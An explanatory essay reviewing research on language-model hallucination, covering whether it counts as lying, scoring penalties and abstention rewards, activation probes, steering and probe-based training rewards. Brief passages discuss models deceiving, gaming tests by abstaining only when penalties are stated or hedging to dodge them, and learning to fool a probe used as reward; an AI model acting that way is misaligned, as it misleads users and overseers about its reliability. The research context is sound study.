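In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares hallucination to guessing in an exam. A student who doesn't know who negotiated a treaty loses nothing by writing "John Smith", and has a tiny chance of being right. Most students would be too embarrassed to do this, let alone invent a whole essay with fake sources. Models lack that inhibition. Alexander had planned to call hallucinations lies, but friends talked him out of it. Lying would mean holding back a better answer, which a model that outputs "John Smith" doesn't have.

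Alexander mainly applies the comparison to pretraining, but it suits right-or-wrong rewards better. He says that training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. In pretraining, though, a model doesn't pick one answer. It divides its probability among all possible next tokens, and any probability it gives to wrong tokens leaves less for the right one, so pretraining does penalize bad guesses. But it doesn't teach the model to flag its guesses for the reader.

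Alexander also says that features related to deception become active when a model hallucinates, and infers that the model knows its answer is unlikely to be right. That inference depends on what the features respond to. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, and a feature that is active on lies might also be active on fiction or bluffing. A second objection, from a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten, is that brain scans have found differences between true and false memories even when people are equally convinced of both. An internal difference between true and invented answers therefore doesn't show that a model knows which answers are true.

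If models lied, we would expect cases where the output is confidently wrong while a probe on the activations is confidently right. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked for such cases in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They illustrate a disagreement with a model that gives "yes" a 70% probability when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe gives that answer a 10% chance of being correct.

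The probes were more accurate than the outputs on all three datasets. On CREAK, for example, GPT-J's outputs were right 50% of the time and the probe 71%. But most disagreements arose because either the probe or the output was unsure. The confident contradictions that would suggest lying were common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. On the other two datasets, the output was often right where the probe was wrong. Both models are very weak by current standards and were not post-trained as assistants, so the proportions may be quite different in today's chatbots.

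Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs*, took questions about cities, films, players and songs that a model answered correctly, then trained it to answer some of them wrongly and to evade others. They call both kinds of reply deception, meaning only that the model has the knowledge and doesn't express it. To check that the model still had the knowledge, they tried various methods of getting round the training and kept only the 75% of cases in which these brought out the right answer. For hallucinations, they used questions that the model had answered wrongly before this training.

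They then steered the model by rotating its activations within a plane based on the difference between correct and deceptive replies. They tried 35 angles for each question and counted a success if any angle worked. The steering restored the right answer for 47% of the evasive replies and 45% of the wrong ones, but for almost none of the hallucinations.

The result supports Alexander's point that a hallucinating model usually has no better answer to hold back. But it is weaker evidence than the contrast suggests. The steering was designed to reverse deceptive replies, so we wouldn't expect it to work as well on other errors. Lu and colleagues also treated every wrong answer from the original model as missing knowledge, so they would have counted facts the model had stored badly as missing. They infer that controlling a model's behaviour can't resolve hallucination, but they tested only whether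 steering produced the right answer. They didn't try to steer hallucinating models to abstain, which would also have removed the falsehood.

*Worth Reading* (2026), a blog post about Alexander's essay, equates shameless guesses with bullshit. It objects to the word "hallucination" for suggesting that nobody is responsible, whereas we all know who is responsible for bullshit. This objection is about companies, and it holds whether or not the model has anything like an intention.

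When a model invents a birthday, the date is a guess, because the model has no better information. Presenting the guess as fact is misleading, especially if the model's activations indicate that it can't answer the question. To call the answer a lie, we would also need evidence that the model represents that particular date as false and gives it in order to mislead.

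## Changing the scoring and the training reward

If models guess because scoring penalizes a wrong answer no more than "I don't know", the obvious remedy is to penalize wrong answers more. Developers could do this in the tests used to compare finished models, in the rewards used for training, or in both.

### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for giving that answer is

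p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

With no penalty, the threshold t is zero and any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

In the earlier example of a 100-question test, one model guessed and got 64 right and 36 wrong, while another got 60 right and abstained on 40. With L = 1, the guesser scores 64 − 36 = 28 and the other model still scores 60. Any penalty above L = 1/9 would put the abstaining model ahead. At 1/9 the two tie, because the 36 errors subtract the 4 points that the lucky guesses earned. The threshold is then 10%, the share of guesses that were right.

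A test can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when p is above t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts these scores to the version that penalizes wrong answers. With t = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. The conversion is easy to get wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a follow-up on open models, notes that OpenAI's preprint gave a penalty of 2 where a 75% threshold requires 3.

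### Stating the rules in the question

Exams for people have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add the open rubric, a test question that states how errors and abstentions will be scored. They recommend stating the scoring because a model can't adjust its answers to a penalty that isn't in the question, and because the right penalty depends on the situation. For example, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

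They tried this on the four models and 4,326 SimpleQA questions from their experiment with the consistency check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. To each question they added a line telling the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below t, and that an abstention would count as t of a right answer. With no penalty, the line told the model never to abstain. The table shows the average scores, with arrows for the effect of adding the check:

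| | Rules not stated, L = 0 | Rules not stated, L = 1 | Rules stated, L = 0 | Rules stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

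The check lowers every model's plain accuracy but raises every model's score when the scoring rules are stated. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such methods.

The contrast at L = 0 partly reflects a change in the check itself. A model told never to abstain can't do so when its answers disagree, so it picked the better of its two answers instead. Gemini's score fell from 0.71 to 0.61 when the check made it abstain, and rose from 0.71 to 0.73 when the check made it choose. At L = 1, the check raised every score even when the rules weren't stated, so a penalty alone would have given developers a reason to adopt it. Stating the rules also lets one model guess in a quiz and abstain when errors are serious.

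Stating the rules without the check also changed the models' behaviour. At L = 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude had been abstaining on about a third of the questions, and telling it never to abstain raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. But for Gemini and GPT-5, the check alone helped more than stating the rules alone. The check also takes more computation, since the model has to produce two answers and compare them.

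(It isn't certain which OpenAI model produced these figures. The paper names GPT-5, but a guide to the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, names GPT-5.2.)

### Higher stakes and overconfidence

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, even though the questions stated the penalty. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero.

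A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right. If a model answered only when its chance of being right was above 75%, more than three quarters of its answers should be right. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without any instructions, 71% of Gemini's responses were right and 28% were wrong, so about 72% of the answers it gave were right. It needed only to drop some of its worst guesses to reach 75%, but it still fell short.

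A simpler instruction can fail too. OpenAI asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to overconfidence, meaning that the models overestimate their chances of being right. But a model could also estimate its chances well and fail to apply the threshold. To distinguish these explanations, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gets the model's own estimate by making it answer every question and then asking how likely the answer is to be correct. The paper also words the scoring rule in several ways to help check whether a model is responding to the threshold or only to a phrase like "I don't know".

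*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that models do act on their confidence. Models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain, and the paper estimated the confidence below which each model tended to abstain. The analysis accounted for each question's difficulty and subject, because a model that was only avoiding certain kinds of question could otherwise seem to be acting on its confidence. If this is right, the models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment probably already used their confidence, but needed more accurate confidence estimates or a stricter threshold for answering.

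Those estimates have to be more precise when the penalty for a wrong answer is very large. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100 points. At 100 points, the threshold for answering is 100/101, or about 99%, so a model has to distinguish an answer that is 98% likely to be right from one that is 99.5% likely.

### Rewarding abstention during training

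Unlike instructions, a training reward changes the model's weights, so it can teach the model to abstain without being asked. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two rewards. Both give 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The binary reward also gives −1 for an abstention, while the ternary reward gives 0.

In the earlier reinforcement learning example, a model abstained in eight of ten attempts and guessed in the other two. If both guesses are wrong, the binary reward has no effect, but the ternary reward averages −0.2. Abstentions score above this average and become more likely, while guesses become less likely. If one guess is right and the other wrong, the average is 0, so the likelihood of abstaining doesn't change. Abstention therefore becomes more likely whenever fewer than half of the guesses are right, which matches the 50% threshold for L = 1.

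Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks. The table gives the averages when the models had no documents to consult. The abstention rates are whatever remains after right and wrong answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
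| Llama, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen before this training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that rewards can cause guessing. The models started out the same and trained on the same questions, and only the score for abstaining differed. The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention, while the ternary reward more than tripled it. The experiment did not examine leaderboards or the rewards companies use for their own chatbots.

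Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points and reduced its wrong answers by about two thirds. Llama also abstained selectively. It was right on 38% of the questions it tried to answer before training and 60% afterwards. If it had learned to abstain at random, this figure would have stayed at 38%.

It was much less selective on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four benchmarks, where it gave 8.2% right answers and 16.0% wrong ones. Only about a third of its attempts were right, well below the 50% threshold, so it would have scored better by always abstaining. The selectivity carried over better to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Llama's wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% with the ternary reward and its accuracy rose slightly.

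Training reduced wrong answers less in larger models, which gave fewer of them to begin with. On CRAG, with documents to consult, the rate of wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 27.1% to 18.2% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Choosing the reward for abstaining

An abstention can be given a score other than 0. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, the expected score for answering is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of being right. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is above (1 + r)/2. Setting r to −0.5, 0 or 0.5 gives thresholds of 25%, 50% or 75%.

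Wei and colleagues tried these three values and concluded that 0 was best, but the best value depends on how heavily errors are penalised. They judged the models by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the score for L = 1 and so the one that r = 0 trains a model to maximise. If we rescore their results at L = 3, the model trained with r = 0.5 comes out ahead, with 50.5 − 3 × 15.8 = 3.1 against 56.6 − 3 × 19.4 = −1.6 for r = 0.

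They also tried giving a full point for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This did slightly worse than the simple ternary reward, which they attribute to the list of failed questions going out of date as the model learns.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied r for two smaller models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3-4B. The questions came from medical entrance exams in India and had four options, to which Jha and colleagues added "I don't know". Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

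| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The thresholds given by the formula explain much of the pattern. At −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing correctly at random, so abstaining is never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. Granite's collapse into total abstention also makes sense. Before training, it answered just under half of the questions correctly. If a model has no way to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, every answer seems equally likely to be right, and the best policy is to answer everything until the threshold passes that likelihood and then answer nothing. Granite came close to this policy, while Qwen, which could answer more questions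 correctly, continued to answer some and abstain on others.

Even for Qwen, the gain depends on how heavily the test penalises errors. With the "I don't know" option but no training, it got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. After training with r = 0.3, it got 48.0% right and 10.3% wrong, so both fell by about 17 percentage points. Its score barely changed at L = 1, from 38.1 to 37.7, but rose from −16.5 to 17.1 at L = 3. These figures are rough because the test set had only about 100 questions.

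Rewards can also fail to produce any abstention. On mathematics problems without answer options, Granite almost never abstained before training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the replies a model produces, and after training Granite never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning, on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". This led Granite to abstain on 39% of the problems, but it lost many more right answers than wrong ones. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, right answers fell from 66% to 35% and wrong ones from 34% to 26%.

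The choice of grader also matters. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule-based program instead of a language model to grade answers, Llama abstained on nearly every question. Its reported scores imply that it got essentially no answers right. A strict program may reject correct answers worded differently from the reference, which would teach the model that answering rarely earns a reward.

### Rewarding honest confidence

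A fixed reward for abstaining builds one threshold into the model, but different uses need different thresholds. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) states the threshold in the question and uses it to score each reply. With a threshold τ, a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0. At τ = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85. This turns the open rubric into a training reward, so one model can be trained with many thresholds.

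Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and leave the threshold to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, using the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 80% confident earns 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. If it had admitted to only 10% confidence, the wrong answer would have cost it just 0.01.

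Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is then

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary, because a model rewarded only for accurate confidence could earn a perfect score by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. The form of the penalty also matters. With the logarithmic penalty that forecasters often use, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.3, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

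Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack what it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
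|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Prompting the other trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On the other datasets, rewarding right answers alone made calibration worse than before training, as the incentive view predicts.

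The remaining error of 0.21 on the other datasets is large. A model overconfident by that much may be right on only 54% of the answers to which it assigns 75% confidence, so a user who sets a 75% threshold will accept many wrong ones. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This improved calibration on other subjects but lowered accuracy on them from 50.9% to 43.8%.

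The calibration reward doesn't itself reduce the number of false answers, because the model still answers every question. It reduces hallucination only if the word means a confident falsehood, since a false answer marked "20% confident" isn't one. To get abstentions, someone has to choose a confidence threshold and withhold the answers that fall below it.

### Adoption

Some developers and testers have begun to penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues point to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report released with the model), which includes a net score that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Artificial Analysis reports a similar score. This kind of scoring sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on every question. Kalai and colleagues consider it an improvement on plain accuracy, but too lenient for some uses and too strict for others.

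OpenAI argues that adding a few tests of this kind isn't enough, and that the main accuracy-based tests have to change. By this standard, adoption has only begun, since even Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives more weight to accuracy than to a low hallucination rate.

It is harder to find out whether companies have changed their training rewards. *TruthRL* comes mostly from researchers at Meta, but we can't infer from this how Meta trains the models it releases.

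### Unstated stakes and strategic abstention

People who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how sure it should be before answering, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could set a confidence threshold for each product, such as a high one for medical advice and a low one for a pub quiz. But a model might learn to abstain only when a question mentions a penalty. It would then do well on tests that state their scoring rules and still make up birthdays for ordinary users. Developers therefore still need tests that don't state the rules, and somebody has to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of error in those tests.

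Penalties also let a model score well by answering very few questions. At L = 9, a program that always abstained would have beaten four of the best models of early 2026. Kalai and colleagues propose testing each model at several penalties, including zero, where the score is plain accuracy. The program would score 0 on that measure, while Gemini scored 0.71. A model could also try to avoid penalties with phrases such as "I would guess", which don't fit neatly into right, wrong or abstained. Kalai and colleagues would like tests to handle such phrases, but their own scoring doesn't.

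The most serious limit is that an incentive to abstain helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that its own scoring rule doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of being right. The consistency check has a related weakness, which is that it misses errors the model repeats. If a model says every time that Obama was born in Chicago, its two answers agree and the check doesn't flag them.

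## Detecting and correcting hallucination through activations

Developers can also use a model's activations to find doubtful answers and then block or correct them. The least intrusive method is a detector, which leaves the model unchanged. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, and training changes its weights permanently.

### Flagging invented names and dates

Most of the probes discussed so far judged a short answer to a single question, but chatbots often write several paragraphs that mix true and false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore trained probes to score each token as the model produces it. A program could then flag an invented court case before the model finishes the sentence.

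Obeso and colleagues focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because it is usually clear where an entity begins and ends. They drew on a pool of more than 20,000 questions about subjects such as medicine, law and history, and asked models for as many specific details as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information to judge. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations, so they could have counted a true but obscure detail as one.

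The labels are imperfect in other ways too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. A probe's score therefore partly measures how closely its output matches Claude's judgments.

The simpler of their two detectors is a linear probe, which gives each token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity:

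p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h is a weighted sum of the token's activations, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 2 becomes 0.88. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because often only one of them is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits.

The other detector, a LoRA probe, adds small sets of trainable weights to the model's layers. These adjust the activations to make hallucinations easier to detect, but they can also change what the model writes.

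The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. The last column gives the share of errors the LoRA probe catches when it wrongly flags 10% of correct items.

| Test | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, AUROC | Errors caught by LoRA probe |
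|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes were not trained on HealthBench or MATH, so they can detect some errors in unfamiliar kinds of text. TriviaQA was easier partly because the test excluded questions that the model answered correctly in only some of five attempts. Probes trained only on short answers did much worse on long ones, with AUROCs about 0.10 below those of probes trained on long answers.

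Asking a model whether it has hallucinated is a poor substitute for reading its activations. When Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether a sentence the models had just written contained a hallucination, the AUROC for long answers was only 0.58 to 0.68.

A probe on one model could also detect hallucinations in another model's text, usually scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 of what it scored on text from its own model. This complicates the geometric view. When Llama reads text written by Mistral, its activations reflect only how Llama processes the text, for instance whether a name is unfamiliar or fits badly with its surroundings, and not whether Mistral was guessing. If probes do almost as well this way, much of what they detect may have little to do with how the error arose. Obeso and colleagues had no text-only baseline to test this.

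The method is better suited to invented details than to false relations between real things. If a model writes that a chemist joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1946 when she never did, there is no invented entity to flag. Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase in such cases. "Obama was born in Chicago" is an error of this kind, and Cheang and colleagues had already found such errors hard to detect from activations.

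### What blocking costs

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and a detector blocks every answer it flags. It catches 70% of the wrong answers and wrongly blocks 10% of the right ones, roughly like the LoRA probe on long text:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Blocked | 80 | 140 | 220 |
| Shown to users | 720 | 60 | 780 |

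Blocking reduces the share of wrong answers from 20% to 7.7% (60 of 780), but users also lose 80 right answers. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses L points, blocking 140 wrong answers and 80 right ones raises the total score when 140 × L is more than 80, or L is above about 0.57.

This tradeoff gets worse as models improve. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the same detector blocks 14 wrong answers and 98 right ones, so seven out of eight blocked answers are right.

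Blocking whole answers makes even less sense when they are long. Suppose an answer contains 40 correct details and the detector has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others. The chance of no false alarm is then 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. For long answers, it would be better to mark or correct individual details.

On SimpleQA's short questions, Obeso and colleagues stopped the model and substituted an abstention whenever the detector scored a token above 0.5. Without the detector, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and answered 27.9% of those correctly. With it, the model attempted 19.1% and answered 50.4% of those correctly. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9.5%, while right answers fell from about 21% to 9.6%.

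With a penalty of 1, this raises the score from about −34 to roughly 0, the same score a program would get by always abstaining. Obeso and colleagues themselves consider the method too unreliable for production use, because meaningfully reducing hallucination also eliminates about half of the correct answers.

LoRA probes can also reduce a model's general ability. When Obeso and colleagues trained the added weights only to detect hallucinations, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. When they also penalised changes to the model's output probabilities, accuracy was 71.2%, and the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. A linear probe avoids the problem because it leaves the model's weights and output unchanged.

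### Steering away from confabulation

A developer could try steering the model to abstain, rather than blocking an invented answer. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) wrote 1,510 prompts about real and invented things, including proteins, celebrities, airports and diseases. When asked for the early signs of the made-up "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", Llama 3 8B listed headaches, numbness and muscle weakness.

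They made a steering vector as follows:

1. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, in the 14th of the model's 32 layers.
2. They compressed the activations to a few directions, each of which uses only some of the 4,096 numbers.
3. They averaged the compressed activations for real things and for invented things, and converted the difference between the averages back into a list of 4,096 numbers.
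4. While the model wrote a reply, they added a multiple of this list to its activations in the same layer.

Llama replied that there was no such disorder when the vector pushed it away from confabulation. Pushing it toward confabulation produced a different set of invented symptoms. A vector made only from the questions about celebrities also reduced confabulation in the other categories.

At moderate strengths, the model still answered most questions about real things, but at extreme strengths it began to abstain on those too. Strong steering could also make the text incoherent, though the compressed vector caused less incoherence than a plain difference between averages. Ardoin and colleagues found similar effects in two Qwen models and in Falcon-Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

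The direction seems to reflect more than an unfamiliar name. When Ardoin and colleagues trained a classifier on questions about the last letter of a celebrity's name, which require no facts about the person, it did no better than chance on the other categories. But the topic of the training questions also matters. A classifier trained on the medical questions was also close to chance elsewhere, while one trained on ordinary questions about celebrities was right 96% of the time.

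A language model graded the replies by whether they gave information about the thing in question or said that it was unknown. For real things, the grading instructions didn't require it to check whether the information was correct. The experiment therefore shows that Llama kept answering questions about real things, but not that its answers remained accurate.

Vicentino's 2026 workshop paper, *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, gives an example of how misleading this kind of result can be. Vicentino searched a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, for the familiarity features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma. The best feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it did not change when the model abstained.

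Vicentino then switched off 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the autoencoder's dictionary, and the model confabulated more. When Claude checked the answers, wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and right ones had fallen from 8% to 0%. Before that check, the intervention had looked like evidence that the chosen features could be used to control hallucination, because it changed the model's behaviour far more than switching off 200 random features.

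The comparison with random features showed that the chosen features mattered, but not that switching them off was an improvement. The starting accuracy of 8% is also very low for supposedly known entities, so there were few right answers to lose. Ardoin and colleagues used a different model and intervention from Vicentino, so their vector may not have the same fault. To rule out that fault, they would have to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and read each reply to the end, since Kazei's steering often produced the opening of an abstention followed by an invented answer.

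### Hallucination as a trait

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) treats hallucination as a trait of the assistant, like sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them). Researchers can find a direction for such a trait by giving the model contrasting instructions. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), one set of prompts begins "You are a Hallucination assistant" and the other "You are a helpful assistant". The persona vector is the average difference between the activations under the two sets of prompts.

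A model that makes things up on instruction may not be in the same internal state as one that confabulates because it lacks a fact. A vector derived from instructed examples could therefore control instructed fabrication better than it controls ordinary confabulation.

A developer can subtract the hallucination vector while the model runs, or add it during fine-tuning, a method researchers call preventative steering. Adding the vector during training reduces how far the weights shift toward hallucination. Suppose the training examples contain many invented facts, and a model has to move 5 units in the hallucination direction to reproduce them. If the vector supplies 3 units, training has to change the weights only enough to supply the other 2. When the developer removes the vector after training, the model has moved 2 units instead of 5.

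*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on two Qwen models and one Llama model. Subtracting the vector from the original models brought their hallucination scores below 6%, but at the greatest steering strength, Llama's coherence score fell to 40%.

To test preventative steering, the researchers fine-tuned the models on examples of hallucination, which raised their hallucination scores to at least 89%. Adding the vector during this training lowered the scores, but they stayed at 70% or above even at the greatest strength. MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points across strengths. The two methods are hard to compare because the models used to test subtraction hallucinated much less to begin with.

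The vector had a larger effect on the models' responses to harmful requests. After fine-tuning on the hallucination examples alone, attempts to obtain harmful replies succeeded 61% to 91% of the time on one standard test, depending on the model. With preventative steering at full strength, they succeeded 4% to 22% of the time. This reduction was a welcome side effect, but the sycophancy vector slightly increased the success rate on Llama. Each result comes from a single training run.

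Preventative steering limits what a model picks up from bad fine-tuning data. These experiments don't show whether it would also reduce confabulation that comes from pretraining.

### Using probes as a reward

Rewards for abstaining are easiest to apply to questions with known answers. In a long answer, a grader may have to check dozens of claims, which makes training expensive. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, use probes to do most of this checking.

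They started with Gemma 3 12B's answers to the questions that Obeso and colleagues had collected. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims from them and checked each by searching the web. It found 23% of them unsupported, about 15 per answer. Prasad and colleagues used these labels to train the probes for a process with four stages:

1. One probe locates checkable claims in the text, and another estimates the probability that each is false.
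2. If the probability is high enough, Gemma gets a separate prompt about the claim. It chooses whether to keep, correct or retract the claim, and writes a short passage to do so.
3. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions, according to how likely each passage is to resolve the error.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring passages more likely.

For example, Gemma might write that Marie Curie was born in Kraków. If the probes flag "Kraków", Gemma could correct it to "Warsaw" or express uncertainty about the city. To discourage garbled or irrelevant passages that the probe scores highly, Prasad and colleagues multiply the probe's score by legibility and relevance scores from the original Gemma.

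Before training, 69% of Gemma's retractions withdrew the right claim, but only 15% of its attempted corrections fixed the error. We would expect this gap if Gemma often lacked the correct information, since withdrawing a claim doesn't require a replacement.

With the whole system running, Gemma produced 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 test questions. The total has three parts:

1. The trained model made 10% fewer false claims on its own.
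2. Placing corrections in the text while Gemma was still writing accounted for 35 percentage points. A correction can stop later claims from building on an error, and may also make the rest of the answer more cautious.
3. The corrections and retractions themselves accounted for 13 points, after subtracting any new errors they introduced.

If an answer originally had 15 false claims, the full system would leave about 6, while the trained model without the probes would leave 13 or 14. The full system's reduction also depends on generating 32 possible passages for each flagged claim and using the probes to choose one.

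Much of the benefit doesn't require the new training. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, placing the untrained Gemma's corrections in the text reduced later hallucinations by 24.9%. The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model fixed 22%, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly, so it fixed or retracted only about a third of all its hallucinations.

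The training had little effect on general ability. MMLU accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and scores on nine other tests changed by at most about one point. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't reduce errors just by writing less. In rare cases, though, repeated corrections turned the text into nonsense.

Gemini graded both the training examples and the final results. If it consistently labels a certain kind of false claim as true, the probes will learn the error and the evaluation won't reveal it. Prasad and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand to limit this risk.

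Training against a probe can make the probe less reliable, because the model may learn to score well on it without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations. It could still have learned wording that raised the reward without improving accuracy, but Gemini's checks showed that the model's corrections improved as training went on.

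They also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. When they used the probes to choose among 32 passages, the success rate was essentially the same with the trained model's activations as with the original model's. This is encouraging, but it comes from one training run, and they acknowledge that further training might change the result.

The main saving is in computing rewards. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on this for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The comparison leaves out the cost of having Gemini check the millions of claims needed to build the probes.

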